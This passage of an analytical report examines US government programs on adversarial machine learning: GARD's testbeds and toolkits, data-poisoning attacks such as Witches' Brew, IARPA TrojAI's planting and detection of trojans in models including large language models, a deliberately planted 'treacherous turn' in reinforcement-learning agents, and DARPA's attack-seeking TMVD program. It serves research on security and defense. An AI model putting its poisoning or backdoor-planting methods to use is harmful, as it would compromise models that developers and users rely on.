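The final targets were very ambitious, and the one for sound and video was strange. A perfect defense has a DFOM of 1, so its DIBD can exceed 100 only if the baseline recovers less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. If the baseline recovered 5 percent, even a perfect defense would score 20 and miss the target. DARPA seems to have assumed that existing defenses for sound and video recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

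The scores also depend on the attack. DARPA warned that testers could game a related measure, the gap N − M, by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. It also asked how much computing power, time and energy each defense used, so that a team could not win with a defense too slow to deploy.

### Armory

Two Six Technologies, a contractor in Arlington, Virginia, built the testbed, called Armory. A user names a dataset, a model, an attack and a defense in a configuration file, and Armory runs the test in a software container so that another laboratory can repeat it. The attacks and defenses are interchangeable because Armory requires them all to follow the format of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

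Armory's *Scenarios* describes the situations that GARD tested, including speech recognition, speaker identification, tracking pedestrians in video, finding objects in overhead images, and classifying land from combined radar and optical images. In one speech scenario, the attacker tries to make the software transcribe a sentence as one with the opposite meaning while changing as few words as possible. Another scenario involves an overhead-image classifier whose human operator is "either passively monitoring or not monitoring at all". All the scenarios use public or simulated data, as DARPA's ban on attacking military systems required, though several of the tasks resemble military ones.

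Some scenarios needed more than published code. For tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the testers used scenes with a green screen and a record of the lighting. The software fills the screen with a patch and adjusts the patch's colors and perspective to look as though someone had printed it and put it there. Armory lists the attacks for these scenes as "custom" versions of known methods. DARPA had asked for this kind of adaptation, which fits old attacks to new situations without a new principle.

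Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* give results for ordinary models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The detection rows use mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it raises false alarms. The tracking rows use a measure that also counts whether the software follows the same person from frame to frame. The last column shows results with the baseline defense, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.

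| Task | Attack | No attack | Attack | Attack, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead detection, color | Adversarial Patch | 0.65 | 0.05 | not available |
| Overhead detection, color | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Overhead detection, color and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Satellite photographs, 75-pixel patch | Masked PGD | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrian tracking | Adversarial Patch | 0.55 | 0.32 | not available |
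| Pedestrian tracking | Robust DPatch | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The patch used against overhead detection raised the number of false objects from about 3 per image to 56 and cut the share of real objects that the model found and labeled correctly from 68 percent to 19. Adding a depth sensor helped only a little, and it gave the attacker a second kind of data to manipulate. Compression made almost no difference to detection and made tracking worse.

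These results show how well the attacks worked on undefended or barely defended models, not how well GARD's own defenses worked. Most of the tests were also small, with 20 simulated images or videos each, though the satellite test used 100.

The two results are missing because Armory could not run its strongest patch attack against compression. Its version of the compression step was not fully differentiable, so the software could not calculate a gradient through it. A careless reader might mistake the absence of a successful attack for robustness. But where a suitable attack did exist, in Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, 99 percent of simulated patches produced the attacker's chosen object with or without compression.

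### APRICOT

DARPA lists APRICOT among GARD's products. MITRE researchers built this dataset of photographed patches because tests of physical attacks had mostly used fairly controlled settings. They chose ten everyday categories, including apple, clock and person, and three public object detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. For each combination they made one circular and one square patch, for a total of 60. The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that was not there. Braunegg and colleagues give the example of a patch on a road that makes a self-driving car brake for a nonexistent vehicle.

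The team printed the patches ten inches wide on matte card. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers photographed them with their phones in public places, indoors and out, from whatever distances and angles they liked. They took 1,011 photographs, in which the patch typically filled about 2 percent of the picture. GARD was due to start that December, so the photography seems to predate most of its work.

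The team first tested the patches digitally, by pasting them into other photographs. A patch used against the model it was made for produced the chosen object 50 percent of the time for Faster R-CNN, 39 percent for RetinaNet and 23 percent for SSD. In the real photographs, these rates fell to 17, 3 and 6 percent. Making the detector report any false object at all was much easier. Across all patches, including those made for a different model, this happened in 38 percent of photographs for Faster R-CNN, 31 percent for RetinaNet and 17 percent for SSD.

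Patches worked much better when they filled more of the picture. Those made for Faster R-CNN and tested on it produced the chosen object in 15 percent of photographs where they filled less than a tenth of the picture, and in all nine where they filled between a tenth and a fifth. Nine photographs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the digital tests show the same trend. Targeted success also fell as the angle became steeper, which is unsurprising, since the team had not included that kind of distortion when it made the patches.

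The same data suggested that patches are easy to spot. A detector trained on patches pasted into ordinary photographs found the printed ones with an average precision of 0.94, and a detector trained on patches of random noise did almost exactly as well. Both had apparently learned to look for bright, busy shapes, so a patch with the colors and textures of its surroundings might escape them. The researchers expected that an attacker with white-box access to the patch detector could evade it.

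Other researchers used APRICOT for defense. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added outlines marking which pixels belong to each patch, to help people develop software that finds and removes patches. A follow-up dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, replaced the printed patches with green screens at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Testers can fill these screens with patches designed to beat a new defense, which the 60 fixed patches in the original dataset did not allow.

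### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The most widely used tool in the collection is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM created before GARD. Ecosyste.ms' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* dates the tool's public repository to March 2018, 11 months before DARPA's call for proposals. IBM later gave the project to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research. Its current host, LF AI & Data, acknowledges partial DARPA funding.

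ART lets programmers attack models built with different software through one standard interface. They wrap the model in this interface, choose an attack and set its strength, and the library returns the altered inputs. It handles images, tables, audio and video, and covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and privacy attacks.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists 56 evasion attacks, or about 47 if versions of the same attack for different programming frameworks are counted once. Its *art.attacks.poisoning* page describes at least 11 poisoning attacks. The documentation also lists 16 distinct ways of cleaning up or altering data and nine training methods as defenses, along with methods for detecting attacks and modifying finished models. AppSec Santa, a software review site, counted more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses in version 1.20.1, from July 2025. By either count,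 the number of attacks has grown faster than the number of defenses since 2022, when the project reported 39 attacks and 29 defenses.

Several of the evasion attacks need no access to a model's internals. HopSkipJump, for example, needs only the model's final labels. The library also includes components for physical attacks, such as simulated rotation, blur, camera noise and changes in brightness and contrast, so a user can average over viewing conditions without writing that code.

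It is harder to tell how many people use ART. GitHub, which hosts the code, lets users bookmark a project with a star or make their own copy, called a fork. Ecosyste.ms counted 5,126 stars and 1,197 forks for ART in March 2025, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* later listed about 6,010 stars and 67 releases. Armory has far fewer stars and forks. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* lists 183 stars, 66 forks and 227 downloads in a month. Armory's developers eventually reserved the original version for GARD's own teams and directed everyone else to a successor. Stars and forks indicate interest, but they don't show what anyone did with the software, and automated systems can account for many downloads.

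Before ART, CleverHans (2016) and Foolbox (2017) already offered ready-made evasion attacks, and Brown and colleagues put their patch code in CleverHans. Someone who wanted to fool an image classifier in 2018 therefore did not need GARD. ART covered a wider range of attacks than these older toolkits, which concentrated on evasion, and it supported more kinds of model and data. How much of this added range came from GARD is unclear, because ART's documentation does not identify the funder of each module.

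### New attacks despite the ban

GARD-funded research on poisoning shows how testing attacks can lead to better ones. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey with several GARD-funded contributors, observed that the field lacked controlled comparisons. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning* (2020), also funded by GARD, supplied a benchmark that tested published attacks under the same conditions. The attacker could slightly alter 1 percent of the training images, and the victim then trained a model from scratch on the whole training set. None of four well-known attacks succeeded more than 4 percent of the time on any of three networks.

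This finding was useful for defense because it suggested that researchers had exaggerated the danger. It also gave attack developers a clear standard to beat. Three months later, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) reported success rates of 45, 36 and 8 percent on the same three networks. Preparing the poison with all three types of network raised the rates to 49, 38 and 35 percent. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote both the benchmark paper and the attack paper.

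Their attack makes a future model misclassify one particular image, such as an X-ray of the attacker's suitcase, without mislabeling any training data. If the attacker could add the suitcase to the training set with the label "safe", ordinary training would push the weights toward that mistake. The attacker can't do that, but can calculate the direction of the push, which is a gradient. The attacker then makes faint changes to a few correctly labeled images until their combined gradient g points the same way as the gradient h from the forbidden example. In other words, the attacker minimizes

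1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

which is zero when the two directions match. A developer who later trains on those images unknowingly teaches the model the mistake.

Geiping and colleagues compromised a standard network 80 percent of the time by altering 0.05 percent of the images in ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while they estimated that the best earlier method would have needed more than 500 days. When they uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for customers, the resulting model ranked the wrong label first in only one of five attempts, but in the top five every time. One defense, a training method that limits the influence of each example, helped, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15 percent lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage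 points.

GARD's testers added the method to Armory, and ART has a module for it. Both also include Sleeper Agent, a related attack that can plant a trigger in a model even if the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture.

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) introduced a new attack and credited GARD with funding it. The method adds faint, regular patterns to images so that a model trained on them learns the patterns instead of the objects. Unlike earlier versions of this attack, it does not require the attacker to train a substitute model on the whole dataset. People can use it to make their own photographs useless to companies that scrape them from the internet, and GARD-funded researchers presented several such attacks as privacy tools.

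This looks like a breach of DARPA's rule, but it may not have been. The solicitation barred teams from developing novel attacks "for use in advancing their research", which might leave room for an attack that was itself the research. The National Science Foundation also supported the paper, and the acknowledgment does not specify which funder paid for what. In practice, the ban did not prevent GARD's money from funding new attacks.

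### The transfer to the Pentagon's AI office

In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency had given some of the program's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon had created the CDAO in 2022 to spread AI through the department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that the CDAO could adapt the open-source tools for military use and pass them on to the rest of the department. DARPA requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

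Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art", but DefenseScoop's account of the event gives no test scores, so it does not show whether any team recovered 95 percent of lost accuracy. It also does not name the tools. If they included Armory or ART, the CDAO received attack code along with the defenses, since neither tool can test anything without it. Any adaptation to military systems would have to happen after the handover, probably much of it out of public view.

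### What an attacker could use

ART would help an attacker most. It replaces weeks of programming with a few lines of code, works on many kinds of model, and includes attacks that need only a model's outputs. It does not provide access to the target, knowledge of how the target processes its inputs, or a way to get a poisoned image into somebody else's training data. To attack a well-defended target, the attacker would also need the skill that Tramèr and colleagues used against 13 defenses.

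Armory is mainly useful to testers, because few attackers need repeatable comparisons between defenses. Its scenarios could still save an attacker time by showing which attacks work on overhead images, tracking software and speech recognition, and by providing tuned settings for them.

The original APRICOT photographs offer an attacker little by comparison. The patches target three public models from before 2020 and usually fail to make even those models detect the intended object. The measured gap between digital and physical success might interest an attacker. The green-screen version is more useful because it lets someone design a patch and estimate how it would look in a real scene without printing anything.

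Google's deliberately broken defenses train people to find faults, a skill equally useful for attacking a stranger's system. GARD's scoring formulas help only testers. The defenses themselves rank between these two in usefulness to attackers, because DARPA required each team to identify its algorithm's "breaking points", which are useful to both buyers and attackers.

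## TrojAI: making trojans in order to detect them

A trojan detector examines a whole model, so testing the detector requires many models, some with trojans and some without. TrojAI's testers trained thousands of their own models, planted trojans in about half, and recorded which ones. They didn't use models from the internet because nobody can be sure what is in them.

Many detectors also learn from examples, so they need models with and without trojans to train on. Researchers at SRI found that one detector's accuracy rose by about 10 percent each time they trained it on ten times as many models.

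Reese and colleagues report that the testers produced 19,264 models, with about 3.3 terabytes of weights. The testers had another 28,235 left over, either because they had made too many or because the models were not accurate enough. Large language models make up 1 percent of the main collection but take up a quarter of its storage.

| Kind of model | Models | In the public training sets |
|---|---|---|
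| Language tasks, such as judging the tone of a review | 6,882 | 2,346 |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 4,694 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 852 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 588 |
| Object detection | 918 | 265 |
| Large language models | 194 | 25 |
| Total | 19,264 | 8,770 |

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) describes complete security of the AI supply chain as the only guaranteed protection against trojans, but Kiran Karra, an engineer there, said the chain "will probably always have holes".

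### How the testers planted trojans

Most of the trojans came from poisoned training data. For the early image rounds, the testers' software pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and added a colored polygon, the trigger, to some of the signs. It then changed the labels on those pictures to the wrong answer the testers wanted. Some triggers worked on every kind of sign and others on only one. For the narrower triggers, the testers also trained the model on correctly labeled pictures of other signs with the polygon, because otherwise it might have learned to give the wrong answer whenever the polygon appeared.

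A single model could hold up to four triggers. Some worked only in a certain part of the picture or only in a certain color. Others, called "Instagram" triggers, changed the color of the whole picture, for instance by giving it a sepia tone, which made them harder to find with detectors that looked for a small patch.

A trojan in an object detector could change an object's label, but it could also make the model miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or put one in the wrong place. In one of the program's examples, the model detects every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it. In another, the trigger sits in a roundabout, where people could mistake it for public art.

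The first trojaned large language models responded to a fixed phrase with a fixed answer, which made them detectable. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever the testers prompted it with "mercury", so an inspector could read out the trigger. The testers then moved on to trojans that changed the kind of answer a model gave. One model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a made-up product. It wrote new advertisements to suit new questions rather than just repeating those in its training data.

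Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does, so the testers planted trojans by changing the rewards. In the game LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square and normally gets nothing for stepping in lava. When the trigger was present, the testers rewarded it for stepping in lava instead. The original trigger altered the signal between the agent's sensor and its network, which a real attacker could rarely do. In a later version, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares. This pattern can occur in the game by chance, and an attacker could create it just by arranging the surroundings.

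The testers took this idea further with a simulated wheeled robot that drives to a target and avoids an obstacle. Other objects move around at random, and if they flank or tail the robot, it heads for the obstacle instead. The testers also looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. No agent developed this behavior on its own in their simple environments, but the testers found it easy to plant.

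For the cybersecurity rounds, TrojAI's testers trained models to recognize malicious PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. They added triggers only to harmless examples and left the labels correct. The models learned to associate the trigger with harmless examples, so malware carrying it could evade detection. The testers used only changes that a working file or data packet could contain. These trojans come closest to something a criminal might want, but they were in small research models, and the Android apps dated from 2010 to 2012.

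An attacker can also plant a trojan by editing a model's weights, without any training. Reese and colleagues describe Rank-One Model Editing, which treats part of a language model as a lookup table. It finds the internal pattern, or key, that represents a subject and changes the value the model retrieves for it. Researchers outside the program adapted this to trojans, often with attack success rates near 100 percent and almost no loss of ordinary performance. Keltin Grimes, one of TrojAI's testers, and colleagues then made the trigger a whole topic, such as computer science, instead of particular words. Editing takes far fewer examples than retraining, so it is easier for an attacker who already has access to the weights.

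An attacker can also hide a trojan in a network's architecture, such as in the functions between its layers. TrojAI left such trojans out of its tests. Most developers use well-known designs, so a buyer can compare the network with the published version and ask about any differences. A buyer can't check the weights this way, because they differ with each training run.

### The rounds and the public leaderboard

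The program's 27 datasets run from June 2020 to December 2024. In most rounds, the testers published a training set of models and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Teams used the public models to develop detectors, which they sent to NIST as sealed software packages. NIST ran each package offline on the secret models and posted its score on a public leaderboard.

The test models were kept secret so that researchers could not inspect them by hand, which would have defeated the purpose of an automatic detector. But teams could submit about every 12 hours and gradually tune a detector to the test set by watching its score. NIST could use the holdout set to check for this.

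Outsiders could also compete if they named a contact at an institution. Fewer took part than IARPA had hoped, though Reese and colleagues say that researchers around the world used the datasets.

The testers made the rounds harder by publishing fewer examples. The first training set had 1,000 models, while the one for the last round on repairing large language models had two. A detector that needs hundreds of labeled examples is of little use to a buyer who has a single suspicious model.

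NIST originally scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy. For each model, a detector's penalty was −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A detector that gave a clean model a 90 percent chance of having a trojan got a penalty of 2.3. At 99.9 percent the penalty was 6.9, although the mistake is the same in practice. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores but didn't make their detectors better at finding trojans.

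The program therefore switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

The public training sets include labels showing which models contain trojans, so an attacker can easily check which trojans a detector misses. The models would be of little use in an attack, because hardly anyone has a reason to install a model that classifies traffic signs pasted onto street scenes.

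### The Johns Hopkins framework

APL also published software for making trojaned models. Karra, Chace Ashcraft and Neil Fendley released *The TrojAI Software Framework* in March 2020, three months before the first round. They describe it as an open-source tool for embedding trojans in deep-learning models. One part adds triggers to a dataset, and the other trains models on the altered data.

The demonstrations used classifiers of handwritten digits and a reinforcement-learning agent. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, flagged only about 18 percent of the trojaned digit classifiers. The release came four years before the first TrojAI round on large language models, and these demonstrations involved much smaller systems.

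The framework's main advantage is that a tester can train hundreds of models to compare, varying the trigger, the amount of poisoned data and the type of network. An attacker usually needs only one trojaned model, and *BadNets* had already described the basic method in 2017. The framework spares an attacker some programming but, like ART, provides no way to reach a target.

### Looking for trojans in the weights

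TrojAI's teams settled on two main ways to find trojans. Weight analysis looks for traces of tampering in the model's numbers, usually without running the model:

1. Collect clean and trojaned models similar to the suspect.
2. Summarize each model's weights with statistics, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the clean models from the trojaned ones by these statistics.
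4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect and let the classifier estimate the probability of a trojan.

A simpler version from the University of California San Diego shows why this can work. The last layer of an image classifier holds a list of weights for each class. The network scores a class by multiplying these weights by the features it finds in the image and adding up the results. In most common designs the features are never negative, so training a network to put every image containing the trigger into one class tends to give that class unusually large weights.

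The researchers therefore add up the weights for each class and use Dixon's Q test to look for an outlier. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the range of all the values. Suppose the sums for five classes are 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0 and 7.0. The gap is 4.0 and the range is 5.0, so Q is 0.8. This is above 0.71, the usual cutoff for five values, so the fifth class looks suspicious.

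More general methods have to handle the arbitrary order of a network's neurons. Two networks can behave identically with their neurons in a different order, but a detector that compares weights position by position will treat them as unrelated. One solution is to sort the weights by size first. On models trained from random starting weights for a 2022 competition, sorting raised one ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 and another from 0.44 to 0.90.

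Sorting made detection worse for models that developers had adapted from a shared original, in one case lowering ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Those models' neurons were already in the same order, so sorting discarded useful information. With a shared original, a detector can also subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. The testers trained models from scratch where they could, partly to keep detectors from using this shortcut, but they couldn't afford to do so for large language models.

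Weight analysis can scan many models quickly once somebody has trained the classifier. But it needs a good set of examples, and it works less well on large models, where a trojan can consist of many tiny changes. An attacker who knows the method can also try to keep the weights looking normal. Even when the detector is right, it gives only a probability, with no trigger to show the vendor.

### Working backward to the trigger

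Trigger inversion provides that evidence by searching for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, set the basic approach for image classifiers. For each class t, the detector looks for a patch that turns other images into t. The patch has a pattern p and a mask m, which determines the pixels it covers. The detector solves

minimize E[ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) ] + λ‖m‖

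The first term is small when the patched images fool the model. The second penalizes large patches, and λ sets how much size matters. The search has five steps:

1. Take some clean images and choose a class t.
2. Start with an arbitrary patch and add it to all the images.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the patch so that it fools the model more often and covers fewer pixels.
4. Repeat until the patch stops improving, then do the same for every other class.
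5. Compare the patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a trojan.

For example, the smallest patches that make a model mistake a stop sign for each of five other signs might cover 900, 1,100, 950, 1,000 and 40 pixels. The first four cover much of the stop sign, but the last is far smaller, which suggests that somebody trained the model to respond to it.

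This is almost the same calculation that GARD's researchers used to make adversarial patches. An attacker with white-box access could print the patch that an inspector uses as evidence of a trojan.

The search is slow because it covers every class, and object detectors add many possible locations. Existing methods took an average of 50 hours to scan one of TrojAI's object detectors, but the program allowed 10 minutes. ODSCAN, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, cut this to a few minutes by dropping unpromising candidates early. K-Arm, an earlier method from the same group, used a similar approach to cut scanning time on image classifiers by 62 to 99 percent.

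Text poses another problem because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. The same group's PICCOLO replaces each word of the unknown trigger with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which the computer can adjust gradually. The words that end up with the highest probabilities are the likely parts of the trigger.

For large language models, the group searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. The model has learned that response as a fixed sequence, so after the first word the rest become very likely, much as "mercury" led to "laboratory thermometer". Their method, BAIT, tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the words that follow. BAIT needs only the model's predictions, so it can scan models whose weights are secret. To test this, the researchers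 used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant trojans in their own versions of three of the company's models. Across 125 language models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

### How well the detectors worked

Neither approach won everywhere. Reese and colleagues give these ROC-AUC scores for rounds where teams tried both:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
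|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis performed worse than trigger inversion in the second object-detection round, which used more varied models and data. Trigger inversion was arguably the program's most successful method, especially as models grew larger. Both methods largely failed in the network-traffic round.

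Detectors often needed familiar models to score well. When NIST tested detectors from three image rounds on data from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. One team's detectors, however, generalized better with each round. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, presumably because they made different mistakes.

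Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the first round on large language models. The secret test set had only 12 models. If half had trojans, random guessing would have had a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the models had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses, which suited methods like BAIT.

The testers then tried the same four detectors on weaker trojans, which work less often. The results varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. Weaker trojans had made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. At least in large language models, a detector's score against strong trojans is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle weak ones.

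The testers also studied linear probes, which monitor a model while it runs. A language model represents its input as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The testers averaged these lists over inputs that set off the trojan and over inputs that didn't, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction d. For a new input with the list h, the probe calculates d · h, and a high value means the trojan is probably active.

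For each trojan in 40 models, they trained a separate probe on each layer and recorded the best layer's ROC-AUC score. These scores had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of the models' 32 layers, which suggests that the model detects the trigger early.

The numbers are impressive, but the probes solve an easier problem than the detectors, because they flag inputs that contain a trigger rather than models that contain a trojan. The testers also needed examples of the trigger to train the probes, and a buyer who has those examples already knows about the trojan. The testers chose the best layer after seeing the scores, which makes the results look slightly better than they would in use.

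### Trojans that nobody planted

Throughout the program, detectors raised false alarms about clean models. In most of the first ten rounds, 4 to 14 percent of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The testers suspected that some of these models had real weaknesses that happened to look like trojans.

They call such weaknesses "natural trojans" or "natural vulnerabilities". A model can develop one by learning a shortcut. If nearly all its training pictures of cows have grassy backgrounds, it may learn to recognize the grass. Somebody could then make it label a picture as a cow by adding grass.

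To see how common this was, the testers optimized patches against the traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022. In trojaned models, the search often rediscovered the planted trojan. Of the small patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73 percent produced the same wrong answer as that trigger. After the testers removed such rediscoveries, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool.

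Large patches reliably fooled both kinds of model, perhaps because the models treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Small patches, about the size of the real triggers, worked much less consistently. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses in these models were less severe than planted trojans, which worked almost every time. The test covered only one round of image classifiers, so natural weaknesses may be more severe in other kinds of model.

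Ex-Ray, another method from Purdue and Massachusetts, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones by comparing a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, a patch that makes the model identify Alex as Brian by changing his nose reflects a real difference. If the patch uses something unrelated to either face, it is more likely to be a planted trigger. Adding this check improved one existing detector's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent and another's by 25 percent.

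The difference between a planted trojan and a natural weakness hardly matters to an attacker. Planting a trojan requires access to the model before its owner uses it, but a natural weakness is already there. Anyone with a copy of a clean model can use trigger inversion to look for a pattern that works as a trigger. *Pelican* (2023), by researchers from one of TrojAI's teams, did this with untrojaned models that analyze program code, and found instructions that made them misclassify the code. Trigger inversion may therefore be the program's most useful product for attackers, even though its purpose is purely defensive.

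### Removing a trojan

TrojAI's second task was to make trojaned models safe to use. Some of the teams' methods reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger, and others blur or filter inputs to destroy the trigger. The most ambitious methods change the model itself. Selective Amnesia, for example, retrains the model on randomly labeled data until it loses both its normal function and the trojan, then restores the normal function by training on a small set of clean examples.

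The testers scored these methods by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that a method removes by the share of accuracy that it preserves:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts ASR from 100 percent to 20 percent and lowers accuracy from 90 percent to 81 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A repair that deleted the model's knowledge would stop the trojan but score close to zero.

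Repairs worked fairly well on traffic-sign classifiers. A method from SRI that corrects the model's internal signals scored above 0.9. Large language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trojans still worked 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced that rate to 41 percent, but its models then answered only 25 percent of questions correctly on a four-choice general knowledge test, the score expected from random guessing.

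Reese and colleagues call removing a trojan without damaging the model "an unsolved scientific problem" and say that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They are harsher about large language models, which they call a "security crisis." They say traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The perfect scores on the leaderboard don't necessarily contradict this, because they came from a round with fixed phrases, and the program's largest models had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

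### What the teams published

The final report lists 127 publications by TrojAI's researchers and testers. Sorting them by title gives roughly these totals:

| Main subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 34 |
| Detection | 36 |
| Mitigation | 12 |
| Mixed or other | 45 |

The last group includes surveys and many papers on general machine learning. The classification is uncertain because whether a paper is mainly about attack or defense isn't always clear from its title. Leaving out the five most doubtful attack papers would reduce the attack total to 29. Either way, the teams published about as many papers on attacks as on detection, and many more on attacks than on removal.

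Some of the attacks on the list plant trojans in models for medical records, code search and image description. The attacks that don't use trojans include methods for impersonating people to face-recognition systems, making adversarial patches without access to a model's internals, and bypassing language models' safety training.

The Army Research Office had excluded new forms of trojan attack from the program, but some of this work is hard to describe as anything else. Researchers at Indiana University studied why trigger inversion works and found that the outputs of trojaned models often change slowly around inputs that contain the trigger, which helps a gradient-based search find the trigger. They then developed GRASP, which they call an attack enhancement technique, to make triggers harder to find this way, and showed that it evaded detectors based on trigger inversion.

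GRASP showed which assumption trojan detectors depended on and how to break it, which was useful to both defenders and attackers. The final report presents it as part of the program's research on detection. It is less clear whether the other attack papers came from the program, because the list covers what the teams produced while TrojAI was running and does not identify which work IARPA funded.

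## TMVD and SABER: programs that asked for attacks

DARPA told GARD's teams not to invent attacks, but asked for new ones in two other programs. Techniques for Machine Vision Disruption (TMVD), from 2020, sought ways to fool image-recognition software without knowing how its developers had built or trained it. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), from 2025, pays contractors to attack military ground vehicles and drones in field exercises. DARPA describes both as steps toward more dependable AI, but the results could also help the US military attack an enemy's AI.

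### Techniques for Machine Vision Disruption

DARPA asked for TMVD proposals by May 14, 2020, less than six months after GARD's planned start. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Tech That Can Trick Computer Vision* reported that the techniques had to work without any knowledge of the target's training images, training algorithm or architecture. DARPA also wanted them to be "universal". They had to work on pictures of different content, scale and resolution and on several kinds of neural network, and show promise for video.

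In the first phase, researchers would develop attack algorithms and demonstrate them on at least three networks. In an optional second phase, they would test the attacks further and work out why they succeeded. DARPA offered up to $1 million for at most 18 months of work.

Gregory Avicola, the program manager, told Nextgov that TMVD was "a basic research effort intended to push the research community". DARPA hoped that studying universal attacks would reveal something about neural networks in general and lead to more robust designs.

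This explanation fits the second phase better than the first. DARPA required working attacks but left explaining them to an optional second phase, though its short projects often have one. The ban on inside knowledge is also odd for basic research, because someone studying why networks fail would learn most by looking inside them. Attacks that work without that knowledge are useful mainly to people attacking a stranger's system, but they also show defenders what a stranger could do to theirs, so the ban is not enough to establish what DARPA wanted the attacks for.

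### The Riverside project

A team at the University of California, Riverside, won almost $1 million under TMVD, with the Xerox research company PARC as a partner. The university's announcement (Ober, 2020) presented the project as defensive in its headline, *UC Riverside computer scientists receive grant to improve security*, but explained in the text that the work would focus on generating attacks and that defenses could come later.

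The team studied scene context, meaning which objects usually appear together. Its members had already published a defense that used context to detect out-of-place objects, such as a speed limit sign at a pedestrian crossing. Amit Roy-Chowdhury, who led the project, said in Route Fifty's *Thwarting adversarial AI with context awareness* that context could help develop "both better defenses as well as better attacks". An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can also make its software miss the crosswalk, so that the false sign no longer looks out of place.

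Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) built an attack on this principle in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*. The attack changes the detector's labels for other objects in the picture, or makes the detector report objects that are not there, so that the scene fits the false label. The attacker sends the target two to six versions of the picture and stops when one works. On average, the attack's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than that of attacks that ignored context.

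The next version needed no feedback. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) prepared each picture on a substitute detector and gave the attacker one try. The target's defense raised an alarm if it detected objects that never appeared together in ordinary pictures. The attack succeeded only if the target gave the chosen object the attacker's label and the defense raised no alarm.

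The team tested 500 photographs, each with two to six objects. The table gives success rates for attacks prepared on the detector Faster R-CNN. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 10 allows a change of about 4 percent.

| Limit on pixel changes | Attack | Success on the substitute | Success on three other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ignores context | 30% | 14–18% |
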